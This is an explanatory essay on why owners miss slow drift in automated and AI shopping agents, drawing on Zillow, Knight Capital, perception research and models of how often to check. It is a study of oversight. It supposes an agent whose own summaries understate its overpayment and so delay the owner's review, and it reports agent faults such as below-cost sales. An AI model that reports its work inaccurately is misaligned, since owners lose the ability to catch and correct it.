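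Zillow also bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 but sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). For thousands of homes, it therefore had no sale price yet to compare with what it had paid.

Zillow's public explanation changed within about two weeks. On October 18, it paused new purchases and blamed a backlog in renovations. On October 31, the bank KeyBanc reported that Zillow was listing many homes for less than it had paid. Two days later, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it was closing its home-buying service. It cut the stated value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back, and it forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses. *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) describes a Bank of America study of more than 300 homes that also found heavy overpayment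 in some cities.

Some outsiders may have noticed the problem earlier. The data company YipitData says in its own marketing that in early September it projected Zillow Offers would fall far short of its revenue forecast. But a revenue shortfall doesn't show that Zillow was overpaying for homes, and Zillow attributed this one mainly to limits on how many homes it could renovate and resell.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices had been far less predictable than expected. On the earnings call, Zillow Group said it had aimed to keep its results within two percentage points either way, but they had swung from a gain of 5.76% to an expected loss of 5% to 7%.

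Later accounts put more of the blame on how Zillow used its forecasts. Court rulings from 2024 and 2025, which Zillow Group (2026) attached to a Supreme Court petition, summarize the investors' allegations. Zillow allegedly started "Project Ketchup" to catch up with competitors, and managers raised the software's offers by up to 7%. Purchases more than doubled in a quarter, and Zillow publicly credited better pricing models and strong demand. The rulings decide only whether investors can sue as a group, not whether Zillow misled them. Zillow doesn't dispute that the manual increases existed; its defense was that it first revealed them in November 2021.

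In *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021), the economist Amit Seru gives *adverse selection* as a second reason. Owners know about faults that the software can't see, so those whose homes are worth less than they appear are the most eager to accept its offers. Seru and three colleagues had described the risks of quick, automated home buying in a working paper in December 2020, almost a year before the service closed.

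An invented example shows how the two explanations combine. Suppose the software values homes correctly on average, with errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of σ = 5%. If owners accept only offers above what their homes are worth, half accept, and the average overpayment on those homes is

σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.8 × 5% = 4%.

Adding 7% to every offer raises the share of sellers who accept to 92% and the average overpayment to 7.8%. Purchases almost double, which could look like evidence of a better pricing model. Real sellers also care about speed and convenience, so they may accept less than full value, and the actual overpayment could be smaller.

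If Zillow's managers deliberately raised its offers for homes, some of the overpayment was the owner's choice rather than drift by the software. The homebuying service lost an estimated $881 million (Full Stack Economics, *How Zillow's homebuying scheme lost $881 million*). According to Zillow Group (2022), the remaining homes sold faster and on better terms than the company had projected, so its November forecasts were wrong again, this time because they were too pessimistic.

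### Faults in language-model agents

Researchers have found some faults in language-model agents that did not produce a dramatic loss. In Project Vend, a 2025 test in which Anthropic had a Claude model run an office shop, the model sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. A trading agent on DX Research Group's platform still cited deleted strategy text after three weeks.

Researchers found both faults by examining detailed records. An ordinary owner would have had a harder time noticing them, because a shop can lose money on one product while its other sales look healthy.

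These examples show that an agent can depart from its instructions for weeks without setting an absurd price or causing a ruinous loss. They come from trials that researchers were already studying, so they aren't evidence of how often ordinary owners' agents have similar faults.

### Who noticed, and what they saw

| Case | Duration | Cost | First to notice | Signal | Earlier warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
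| *The Making of a Fly* | Perhaps seven weeks | Apparently little or nothing | A would-be customer | A price of $1.7 million | None known |
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | More than $460 million | Employees and the stock exchange | Huge positions and trading volume | 97 emails; the loss in 2011 |
| RepricerExpress | About an hour | Unclear; thousands of pounds or more for some sellers | Competitors, shoppers and sellers | Penny prices; floods of orders | The 2012 fault; Amazon's plan to tighten its price checks |
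| Zillow Offers | About half a year | $881 million | Unclear; outside analysts were early to publish | Homes listed for less than Zillow had paid | Unexpectedly high profits; the 2020 working paper |
| Agent using a deleted strategy | At least three weeks | Not reported | The platform's researchers | Old instructions in its reasoning | None known |

The three fast failures support the idea that people notice what is absurd or ruinous. The book's price rose more in one day than prices in the household example rise in fifty weeks. Penny prices brought in enough orders to alert sellers who weren't watching their listings, and Knight's trades were visible in the exchange's total volume.

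The evidence that outsiders notice first is weaker. They did so with the book and with some of the sellers hit by the penny prices. At Knight, employees and the exchange noticed at about the same time. At Zillow, executives saw unusual profits months before outside analysts published evidence of overpayment, though it is unclear when the executives understood the problem. Outsiders' complaints also led Uber to discover that most of its advertising was doing little, but the complaints were about where the advertisements appeared, not about wasted money.

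Outsiders may notice a bad price before the owner does if they can see it and the owner isn't checking. Anyone could open the book's page on Amazon, and analysts could compare Zillow's asking prices with public records of what it had paid. But if a household's agent pays $25 for coffee that costs $20 elsewhere, no outsider can easily see it except the shop, which has no reason to object.

Simple limits would have stopped the fast failures early. A maximum price of $1,000 would have ended the book's price spiral, and a minimum price for each product would have blocked the penny sales. The SEC faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving its system with those entering it, which would have shown that 212 requests had produced millions of orders. A simple limit would not have been enough at Zillow, because an offer 5% too high for a particular house looks like a normal offer. Zillow needed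 an independent benchmark for each purchase, as the household does.

### The failures that nobody noticed

A list of known failures leaves out those nobody noticed, and it is more likely to miss slow drift than a sudden collapse. This is a *selection problem*, since the features that draw public attention to a case also determine whether people can study it.

A list of published cases can't show how common slow drift is without a separate estimate of how many slow cases go unnoticed. Suppose ten owners suffer fast failures, and nine of these become public. Another 1,000 owners suffer slow drift, and one of their cases becomes public. The list then contains nine fast failures and one slow one. It would look the same if only ten owners had suffered slow drift and one of their cases had become public, although slow drift would be a hundredth as common.

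Known cases could exaggerate how often outsiders notice a failure first, because an outsider who finds a $23 million book has a good story to publish, while a company that catches its own mistake may quietly fix it. They could also exaggerate how often failures are absurd or ruinous, because those are the ones that attract reporters and regulators.

Eisen thought it impossible that his laboratory had found the only price spiral of its kind. The SEC described Knight's $7.5 million loss from 2011 in an order about the much larger loss the following year. If Power Peg had never started, far fewer people might have heard about the test data behind the 2011 loss. A pricing rule that cost its owner 1% a year would be even less likely to leave a public record.

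## Why people miss slow change

If a household never notices that its agent is slowly overpaying, a reporter or regulator will never hear of it. Real frogs try to escape slowly heating water when it gets uncomfortably warm, contrary to the story people often use to explain such oversights. But people do miss slow changes, for several reasons, and a display that helps with one may do nothing for another.

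Suppose an agent buys a household's coffee, and the price of a bag rises from $20 in January to $25 in December. The household may not notice that the price has changed. It may read the $25 but compare it with last month's $24.60, so it looks normal. It may know that the agent is paying too much and let it pass, as it did with earlier small increases. Or it may have stopped reading receipts because the agent has always done well.

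### Changes that nobody sees

*Change blindness* is the failure to notice a large change in something one is looking at. Experimenters usually produce it by hiding the change behind a brief interruption, such as a blank screen. *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (Simons, Franconeri and Reimer, 2000) tested slow changes instead. Participants watched a photograph for 12 seconds while an object, such as a chimney, faded in or out, or part of the scene changed color. They knew that something would change and had to click on it.

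Other participants saw the original photograph for about 11 seconds, then a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the altered photograph. A third group saw only one photograph from each pair and guessed what the researchers might change. In a preliminary test, nine people saw the two photographs switch instantly.

| How the change happened | Objects found | Color changes found |
|---|---|---|
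| Instantly | 97% | 92% |
| Across a blank screen | 57% | 41% |
| Gradually, over 12 seconds | 64% | 31% |
| Not shown; participants guessed | 16% | 20% |

The figures for gradual change probably overstate how much people saw. If someone who missed a color change still had a 20% chance of clicking on the right place, people saw about (0.31 − 0.20)/0.80 ≈ 14% of the gradual color changes. The size of the changed area made no measurable difference.

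People noticed more color changes when a blank screen interrupted the picture than when the color changed gradually. Simons and colleagues suggest that people who watch a continuous picture expect to notice any change, so they don't memorize the picture, while people who expect an interruption know they will have to remember what they saw. This explanation is speculative, and the difference in detection was barely significant with 12 people in each group. But one participant in a pilot study came to the same conclusion on her own. She studied the picture at the start, closed her eyes until the end and then looked for differences. An owner could similarly compare January's receipt with December's and ignore the ones in between.

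Prices are numbers, so anyone with both receipts can find the difference more easily than between two photographs. But the household has a harder task in other ways, because it doesn't know there is a change to look for and would have to remember prices for months instead of seconds.

### Defending a choice one never made

A household may not notice that its agent has bought the wrong coffee. The closest experiment is on *choice blindness*, in which people accept an outcome they did not choose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

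Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%). The share rose to at most 26% after counting swaps they reported noticing when interviewed afterward. They were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked less alike.

Participants who missed a swap usually explained the choice they hadn't made, and sounded as certain as when they explained a real one. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blond woman. Johansson told BPS Research Digest that the interviews had ruled out politeness as the reason people didn't mention the swap. Futility Closet's *Choice Blindness* (2021) describes a later supermarket experiment in which shoppers tasted the jam they had just rejected, didn't recognize it and explained why they had picked it.

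These participants had made a definite choice seconds earlier, but the household gave the agent only a vague request, so it has no choice of its own to compare with the bag of coffee that arrives. If someone asked why it drinks the medium roast, it might sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with the purchase. An owner's explanation of why a purchase was right is therefore weak evidence that the agent bought what the owner wanted.

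Owners may accept the wrong goods less readily than the experiment suggests. Participants lost nothing by accepting the photograph they had found less attractive, whereas a household has a reason to object to coffee that is bitter or $5 too expensive. Participants also became suspicious once they had caught one swap, so Johansson and colleagues recalculated the results without the trials that followed, and the detection rate fell further. One obvious mistake by an agent might likewise make a household check the agent's other purchases, but slow drift gives no such warning.

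People may also rely on what they did to judge whether they got what they wanted. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through the wrong action. Someone who picks up the wrong bag might remember reaching for a different shelf. An owner who delegates the purchase has no such memory, though the study didn't test delegation.

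### Standards that move

Someone who sees every price correctly can still judge it by a standard that has moved. In 1995, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there. A decline that lasts a century can therefore look modest to everyone who studies it. Pauly called this the *shifting baseline syndrome*. His article was a short essay and didn't measure how fast baselines move.

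In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) tested whether people still remark on unusual weather after living with it for several years. They searched 2.18 billion tweets, posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, for comments about the weather. They then compared counties and times of year in which temperatures had moved away from their 1980s average by different amounts.

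People at first tweeted more about the weather during unusually cold weeks in the colder months. After more than five years of such weeks, people no longer found them remarkable. Comments on humid heat faded even faster, though the estimates were less precise. People appeared to judge the weather mainly against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather, and found that extreme temperatures still made it worse after five to ten years. Discomfort outlasted surprise, which they call a "boiling frog" effect. The study measures what people remark on, which may differ from what they notice. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out that the study doesn't show any effect on people's views about climate change.

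The same could happen with complaints about an agent's prices. A fall in complaints might mean that owners have become used to paying more, while the agent is still wasting their money. It is unclear how fast people's sense of a normal grocery price changes. If the household compares each price with what it paid five weeks earlier, the difference never exceeds 50 cents, even after a year of increases. A statistical baseline that updates itself misses steady drift for the same reason.

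People can also broaden a category when examples of it become rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students, who began to call dots blue that they would previously have called "not blue". In other experiments, people became more likely to call faces threatening when threatening faces became rarer, and to reject research proposals when unethical proposals became rarer.

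As an agent gets worse, its bad purchases become more common. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people became less likely to call a given dot blue. By analogy, an owner who sees more and more overpriced purchases might stop regarding the mildly overpriced ones as overpriced. Asking owners to be consistent may not help much. In the experiments where blue dots became rarer, people's standards still shifted when the researchers warned them about the change, told them to keep their standard constant and even paid them to do so.

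A sudden change in the number of blue dots had the same effect, so these experiments don't show that slow changes are especially hard to notice. The direction of the effect also depends on the task. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast it with a large body of research, mostly on visual search, in which people become more reluctant to label an ambiguous item a target when targets are rare, and so miss more of them. An owner who scans a long list for an occasional bad purchase may be doing something closer to visual search, and would then miss the largest share of bad purchases in the early months, when they are still rare.

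### Breaches that people let pass

Sometimes people notice a problem and accept it. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the O-rings, rubber seals in one of its booster rockets. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how engineers and managers had come to accept damage to these seals, even though the design was supposed to keep hot gas away from them. When earlier flights returned with damaged O-rings, engineers studied the damage and judged it an acceptable risk. Each safe return then made the next damaged seal seem more normal, a process Vaughan called the *normalization of deviance*.

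The engineers saw and recorded the damage but had stopped treating it as a breach of the original design, so a clearer display alone would not have been enough. Similarly, a household might know that its agent pays 10% too much and accept this because it accepted 9% last month. Like other famous failures, Vaughan's case shows how this can happen but not how often it does.

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) reported an experiment on the same idea, but one of them no longer stands by it. In their first study, 76 people looked at pictures of a jar containing about $10 in pennies and approved or rejected estimates of the amount. For half the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the others, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups then judged the same six estimates of about $14. The group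 that saw the gradual rise approved 52% of them, and the group that saw the jump approved 24%.

Even if the figures are right, they don't show that people failed to notice. Approvers earned 4% of each estimate they approved, or 56 cents on a $14 estimate. Approving an inaccurate estimate carried a 10% chance of a random check and a $5 penalty, which cost 50 cents on average. An approver who knew an estimate was false therefore had little financial reason to reject it. In a second study, participants made their own estimates afterward. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for the others, so their own judgment had apparently moved only part of the way toward $14.

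Many Co-Authors is a website where Gino's co-authors report how the data for their joint papers were collected. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote there that a direct replication of a representative study had failed and that he had lost faith in the paper's claims. His entries also state that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that Bazerman never had the raw data.

It is plausible that owners accept overpayment more readily when it grows slowly, but the experimental evidence for this is poor. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš analyzed results from 99 articles and found that few were likely to replicate and that many studies were probably missing from the published record. Studies of people's own misconduct also disagree. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) argues that small transgressions pave the way for larger ones, but in four experiments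 in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, people were more likely to commit severe corruption when they could do so immediately than after engaging in minor corruption.

### Trust in a machine that has done well

*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less because it has usually been right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without careful checking. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some had decided that checking wasn't worth the effort, while others realized only afterward that they had stopped. One participant became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

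In one study, 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that made an automatic check fail, or had a silent defect that passed the checks. People readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others misinterpreted evidence of it.

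An overpriced bag of coffee resembles a silent defect because the payment goes through and the right goods arrive. The experiment suggests that a household could open every receipt, feel that it was supervising the agent and still miss the problem. The experiment is weaker evidence that people check less as an agent succeeds more often, because it compared types of defect and did not follow people through months of good results. That claim rests mainly on what the 12 interviewees remembered.

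Watching an agent closely helps only partly. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people who supervised an agent as it used websites with *dark patterns*, designs that steer users toward something they don't want, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Supervision helped avoid these traps, but it also narrowed people's attention and increased their mental effort. Some traps still worked, even though the supervisors could watch each step and take control at any time.

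### What the screen could show

The best display depends on why the household missed the change. In the running example, a typical purchase rises by ten cents a week while the going price stays at $20. At the end of week 50, the agent's app could summarize the same purchases in several ways:

| Display | What the household sees | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Last four weeks against the four before | $24.85 against $24.45 per purchase, up 1.6% | Very little |
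| Last four weeks against the first four | $24.85 against $20.25, up 23% | Not seeing the change; judging by recent prices |
| Purchases more than 5% above the going price | All of the last 40; none of the first 40 | A changing idea of what counts as overpriced |
| Total paid above the going price | $1,275 since January | Letting each small increase pass |
| Alert when the excess first passes 5% | A message in week 11 | Not looking because the agent has done well |

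Slow drift is hardest to see when a monthly summary compares spending with the previous month, which is the natural comparison to make. The household sees an increase of about 40 cents each month and could easily attribute it to ordinary variation. Comparing the same purchases with the first month shows an increase more than eleven times as large. Also showing the current market price would correct for inflation and reveal whether an agent had overpaid from the start.

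The 5% rule works only if the household sets it in advance and the app keeps it fixed. Otherwise, the household would have to decide each month what "overpriced" means, and its answer might change with its recent purchases. When the household accepts a breach, the display should also show the household's original limit and how often it has made exceptions since. If the household has raised its coffee limit from $21 to $22, then to $23 and $24, a screen that shows only the current limit hides all three increases.

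The app could reveal a switch to the wrong coffee by showing the agent's pick next to the household's own choice for a few purchases a month. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends having users record their view before they see the agent's recommendation, and letting them review related actions together. A list of the month's changes in brand, size and seller would be easier to judge than forty separate receipts.

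An alert could make a silent defect visible, and visible defects are the kind that people caught in the programming experiment. It could also point out choices that the agent made without asking. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitoring systems can find such choices in a long record of an agent's work, along with evidence that the user can check. A useful message to the household would be "I switched to the medium roast at $25; your usual dark roast was in stock at $22." If the household got too many messages, it might stop reading them.

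These displays are inferred from experiments on photographs, dots, tweets and computer code, not on bank statements. People may look harder when their own money is at stake, so a plain list of prices might be enough for some of them. But the household loses only $1 in the first week and $10 in the tenth, so it may be used to the higher prices by the time the losses are large enough to attract attention.

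## What it costs to check and when owners stop checking

A household can have good reason not to check its agent's purchases. Finding the $1 overpayment in the first week of the running example might take an hour, and if the household values an hour at $25, it is right not to look yet. Economists have studied two versions of this problem: when to pay to verify someone's report, and how to divide attention when there is too much to check.

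### Checking only the bad reports

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered a firm that owes money to an investor. Only the firm knows its profit y, unless someone pays for an audit that reveals y without error. Townsend looked for agreements that neither side could improve on without hurting the other. If the rules must settle in advance which results lead to an audit, the best agreement, under certain conditions, is to

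audit only if y < γ,

where γ is a cutoff. Above the cutoff, the firm pays a fixed amount and nobody checks. Below it, the firm defaults, an audit takes place, and the investor accepts less. Ordinary debt works this way. So does insurance with a deductible, because the insurer has no small claims to inspect.

A firm that reports a good year needs no audit because it also pays everything it owes. A shopping agent does not have to pay anything when it reports that "all prices were fair this month", so it can write this whether or not it is true. A household that checks only after a bad report may therefore never check.

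The household could imitate a debt contract by giving the agent $210 a week and reviewing its purchases only when it asks for more. But the agent could stay within the budget by buying smaller bags or worse coffee. Townsend's model doesn't have this problem because the only thing to verify is an amount of money.

### Spending attention where it matters

Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modeled people as receiving information through a channel of limited capacity, an idea from engineering. In the theory of *rational inattention* that followed, people can't take in everything, so they choose what to learn about. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, a review of this work, derive a formula for a simple case. If V is the loss a person expects from deciding without any information, and λ is the cost of a unit of information, the share of the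 uncertainty worth removing is

ξ = max(0, 1 − λ/(2V)).

V is larger when more money is at stake or when the unknown quantity varies more. If λ is $10, a household that expects to lose $20 a month by ignoring prices should remove 75% of its uncertainty about them. If it expects to lose $5 or less, it should ignore them.

V depends on what the household believes. If it thinks that ignoring prices costs $4 a month when the true figure is $50, it won't check or discover its mistake. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that wrong beliefs can do more damage in this theory than in others, because they also misdirect attention. The review gives the example of someone who reads a bank balance more closely if it starts with a minus sign, but slow overpayment gives no such signal.

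### How often to review

Suppose weekly overpayment grows by d dollars each week, and a review costs c dollars and fully corrects the problem. If the household reviews every T weeks, its weekly overpayment climbs from zero to dT and averages dT/2. The average weekly cost is therefore

c/T + dT/2.

The slope of this cost, −c/T² + d/2, is zero when

T = √(2c/d),

and the lowest cost is √(2cd). In the running example, d is $1 and c is $25, so the household should check about every seven weeks, at a total cost of about $7 a week:

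| Weeks between reviews | Reviewing, per week | Overpayment, per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25.00 | $0.50 | $25.50 |
| 4 | $6.25 | $2.00 | $8.25 |
| 7 | $3.57 | $3.50 | $7.07 |
| 13 | $1.92 | $6.50 | $8.42 |
| 26 | $0.96 | $13.00 | $13.96 |
| 52 | $0.48 | $26.00 | $26.48 |

A household loses about $1,350 in a year without a check, while reviews every seven weeks bring the yearly cost to about $370, including the household's time. Adding up whole weeks gives slightly more, because the formula treats the increase as continuous. The exact interval matters little, since checking twice or half as often as the best schedule raises the cost by only 25%.

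At the best interval, the overpayment since the last review, dT²/2, equals c. The household can therefore review once it has probably lost as much as a review would cost.

Some drift is too small to be worth checking for. Over a year, one review at the halfway point saves 676d dollars, which is less than the review's $25 cost if d is below about 3.7 cents. A household with drift that small does best not to check, even though it may lose up to $50.

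### What the formula leaves out

The household doesn't know d without reviewing the agent's spending. If it sees a 10% chance that the agent drifts by $1 a week and a 90% chance of no drift, the expected value of d is ten cents, and the formula gives a review every 22 weeks. By then, a drifting agent would have overpaid by about $250. An early first review is worth more than this calculation suggests, because its result helps the household decide how often to review afterward.

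However, a check that finds no clear problem can mislead owners. In the running example, the average excess after seven weeks is 2%. If individual prices vary by 10%, the standard error of the average over 70 purchases is 1.2 points, so the household could easily mistake the excess for ordinary variation and start checking less often.

Suppose each review finds and corrects the drift with probability q, and otherwise the drift continues until a later review finds it. The average weekly cost becomes

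c/T + (dT/2) × (2 − q)/q.

If q is one half, the household should review every four weeks, and the lowest cost rises to about $12 a week. This assumes that each review has the same chance of success even if earlier ones failed, which isn't true if the household only ever asks whether each item is acceptable.

An agent that writes its own summaries can also delay a review. Suppose the household plans to investigate when weekly overpayment reaches $7, but the summary shows only a quarter of the true amount, perhaps because the agent compares its prices with those at an expensive shop. The review then happens in week 28 instead of week 7, after a loss of about $390 instead of $25. If the household used the same summary for the review, it might correct only the part of the overpayment shown there.

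### When checking takes longer than shopping

Delegation saves time only if checking takes less time than doing the task. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI and not check. If the AI's own running cost is negligible, checked delegation is quicker when

v + efw < w,

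where w is the time the task takes by hand, v is the time a check takes, e is the AI's error rate and f is the share of errors that the check finds. The worker redoes the task after finding an error.

Suppose shopping by hand takes 12 minutes per purchase, the agent gets 20% of purchases wrong, and the owner finds every error by checking and redoes those purchases by hand. With a five-minute check, each purchase takes the owner an average of 7.4 minutes. With a ten-minute check, it takes 12.4 minutes, which is slower than shopping without the agent. An hour's review every seven weeks takes less than a minute per purchase, so most owners will check occasionally or not at all.

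In the model, tiny differences in a worker's ability to find errors can cause an abrupt switch between these ways of working. Better AI can also reduce checking, since each check then finds fewer errors. A worker may stop checking even when errors are expensive for the employer, because the worker bears only part of the loss. For example, if 5% of a company's purchases go wrong at a cost of $100 each, a perfect check saves the company $5 on average. An employee who bears only a tenth of the loss gains 50 cents from the check and won't make it if it takes $2 of effort. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation, because it requires no laziness or misplaced trust. Their result is mathematical, applies to single tasks, and doesn't show how common the problem is.

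Experienced owners may replace routine checks with selective ones. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarizes Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions, including with its programming agent. Experienced users approved actions automatically more often than newer users did, but also interrupted more often when something looked unusual. That may be a good strategy for programming, but it works less well for groceries, because coffee that costs 5% too much doesn't look unusual.

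### What people do with subscriptions

Subscriptions can be used to test whether people check their spending as often as they should, because payments continue until someone cancels. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used the records of a large American card network to study ten popular services. When a bank replaces a card, customers usually have to enter the new details to keep a subscription, so the subscription ends if they do nothing. If people had already been canceling what they didn't want, card replacement would have made little difference.

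The share of original subscribers who were still paying fell by two percentage points in an average month, but by eight points a month around a card replacement. In a model that attributes this difference to inattention, customers had an average 18% chance of reconsidering a subscription each month, or roughly once every five or six months. Inattention raised the services' revenue by an estimated 87% on average, with a range of 14% to 230% across services. At the service with the largest increase, subscriptions lasted 14.2 months on average, compared with an estimated 3.9 months if every customer had paid full attention.

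Some of this delay could be sensible. Suppose a $10 service has a 5% chance each month of becoming worthless to the customer, and checking takes five minutes, with the customer's time worth $25 an hour. The review formula then gives an interval of about three months between checks. Customers of the most closely watched service reconsidered about every two months, which is often enough by this rough standard. Customers of the least watched service reconsidered about every 22 months, which is hard to defend unless the service rarely loses its value.

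The data can't separate inattention from the nuisance of canceling. A model based on nuisance fits about as well for half the services and gives a larger average effect on revenue, 120%. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably more important, and cite a survey in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions. They also cite a newspaper experiment in which fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically, which suggests that some customers know they will forget to cancel. An owner who expects to forget about an agent can ask for a spending permission that expires.

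### Overdraft fees and phone bills

*Limited and Varying Consumer Attention* (Stango and Zinman, 2011) studied Americans who let a market research firm see their checking accounts and sometimes answered its online surveys. A few surveys included questions about overdraft fees, which banks charge when a payment takes an account below zero. In the month of such a survey, the same person was 3.7 percentage points less likely to pay a fee, compared with a base rate of 30%. The effect of repeated surveys lasted up to two years. People made fewer card payments and canceled automatic payments.

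The questions told people almost nothing about their own accounts or fees, so they should have changed little if people were already dividing their attention in the best possible way. People could also have avoided many of the fees by paying with a credit card, which would have replaced a $35 fee with a few cents of interest. The inattention looks more like a mistake than a sensible way to save effort. Still, Stango and Zinman decline to conclude that people are too inattentive, partly because they could not see what people neglected while watching their balances.

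Automatic text alerts reduced bank charges in British experiments. *Sending out an SMS* (Grubb, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested messages that told customers when they were about to incur a charge. Enrolling customers automatically reduced charges for unpaid items and unarranged overdrafts by 17% to 19%, and charges for arranged overdrafts by 4% to 8%. Sending the warnings earlier brought no statistically significant further benefit. Before the experiments, customers could have avoided more than half of their overdrafts by using cheaper money they already had available, but the alerts achieved less than half of the possible savings. An earlier paper from Britain's financial regulator, also called *Sending out an SMS*, reports that only 3% to 8% of customers had signed up for alerts themselves.

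Alerts can be less useful once companies respond to them. Grubb and Osborne (2015), in *Cellular Service Demand*, used American phone bills from 2002 to 2004 to estimate the effect of telling customers when they had used up their allowance. Customers did not keep track of their past use, so the alerts would have given them new information. But after phone companies adjusted their prices, the average customer would have been $33 a year worse off. Jiang (2014) used nationally representative data covering all carriers and estimated an average benefit, but the gains went to heavy users and most customers still lost.

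The phone customers were inattentive, and they also underestimated how much their calling would vary, which cost them $76 a year, according to Boston College Libraries (2015). Without this overconfidence, alerts would have made little or no difference. An owner who is too sure that an agent's prices are stable makes a similar error, and following the attention formula would then lead that owner to stop checking.

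### Remedies and who pays for them

The costs below are for the running example and include both overpayment and the cost of reviews:

| Remedy | Who pays | Weekly cost to the household | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert when prices are 5% above the market | The provider, for the software; the owner, in attention | About $8 | Needs an independent price |
| Permission that expires every six months | The owner, who must renew it | About $14 | The owner may renew without looking |
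| Reviews at random times | The owner | About $10 | Slower on average than regular reviews |
| Shared auditor | All members | About $1 | Finds only shared problems |
| Provider liability | The provider, then customers through prices | Depends on how many losses owners can prove | Hidden losses go unpaid |

The alert costs slightly more than a review every seven weeks, but it costs the household almost nothing when the agent isn't drifting. That is a large advantage if most agents behave well.

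The best evidence on expiring permission comes from subscriptions. Einav and colleagues estimate that requiring an active choice every six months would remove 45% to 48% of the extra revenue that comes from inertia, if prices and the people who sign up stayed the same. Strulov-Shlain argues in *Discussion*, a set of slides about the study, that the right response depends on why people don't cancel. A renewal date helps people who forget, but it may only add another chore for those who find the process tiresome, and a household that taps "renew" without comparing prices gains nothing.

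Random checks are meant to deter dishonesty. If reviews happen at unpredictable times, the best average interval is five weeks and the cost is $10, compared with $7 for regular reviews, because some gaps are long. The extra cost may be worthwhile if someone would otherwise time their behavior around the schedule. Townsend shows that random audits can do better than fixed rules because the threat of an audit encourages honesty even though most audits never take place. If a seller gains $1 by overcharging and would lose a customer worth $100 if caught, checking slightly more than 1% of purchases is enough to deter it. The threat of a check does not correct an agent that overpays because its proxy metric was badly chosen.

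Sharing an auditor reduces each household's cost per review. If an audit costs $5,000 and 10,000 households split the bill, each pays 50 cents. Under the formula, the best interval between audits is then one week, at a total cost of $1 a week per household. Some people already pay for similar help from services that find and cancel unwanted subscriptions. But households can read the audit results and switch agents without paying, which makes the audits hard to fund. A shared auditor also can't check purchases against one family's preferences, such as whether it wanted the dark roast.

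Making providers liable puts the cost on the company that has the best records and can fix the agent. It works poorly if owners must first find the loss themselves. If one household in fifty proves its $1,275 overpayment, the provider expects to pay $25.50 per household, or 2% of the harm. Multiplying the damages by fifty would restore the provider's incentive, but would also encourage false claims. A law could instead require providers to compare prices and refund the excess automatically. Providers would probably recover some of the cost through higher fees, as Grubb and Osborne estimated phone companies would have done. No one appears to have measured how liability affects the providers of shopping agents.

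### Whether competition can replace checking

People rarely weigh the coffee they buy or test a gas pump. They rely on inspectors, other customers and the seller's wish to keep its reputation. Owners of AI agents might do the same. If one company's agent regularly paid 12% too much, a journalist or a rival could test it against others and publish the result, and customers would leave. A few owners who check carefully could protect everyone else, as long as the company couldn't identify them and treat them better.

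The argument works for differences that buyers can see, such as a monthly fee or a late delivery, but overpayment is harder to see. In Anthropic's market for second-hand goods, people whose weaker agents got worse prices rated their deals as fair as other people rated theirs. Competition may even favor the worse agent. Suppose a household spends $200 a week on goods. One agent charges $5 a month and finds the best prices, while another is free but steers the household toward goods that cost 2% more. The free agent looks $5 a month cheaper but adds about $17 a month to what the household spends on goods.

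British banks competed for customers for years, but high overdraft charges remained. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that prices regularly exceeded the equivalent of 10% interest a day and that customer awareness was low. The regulator then simplified the charges and acted against high fees for unarranged overdrafts. This saved customers almost £1 billion, according to the regulator's statement in Retail Banker International, which also reports that few people switched banks.

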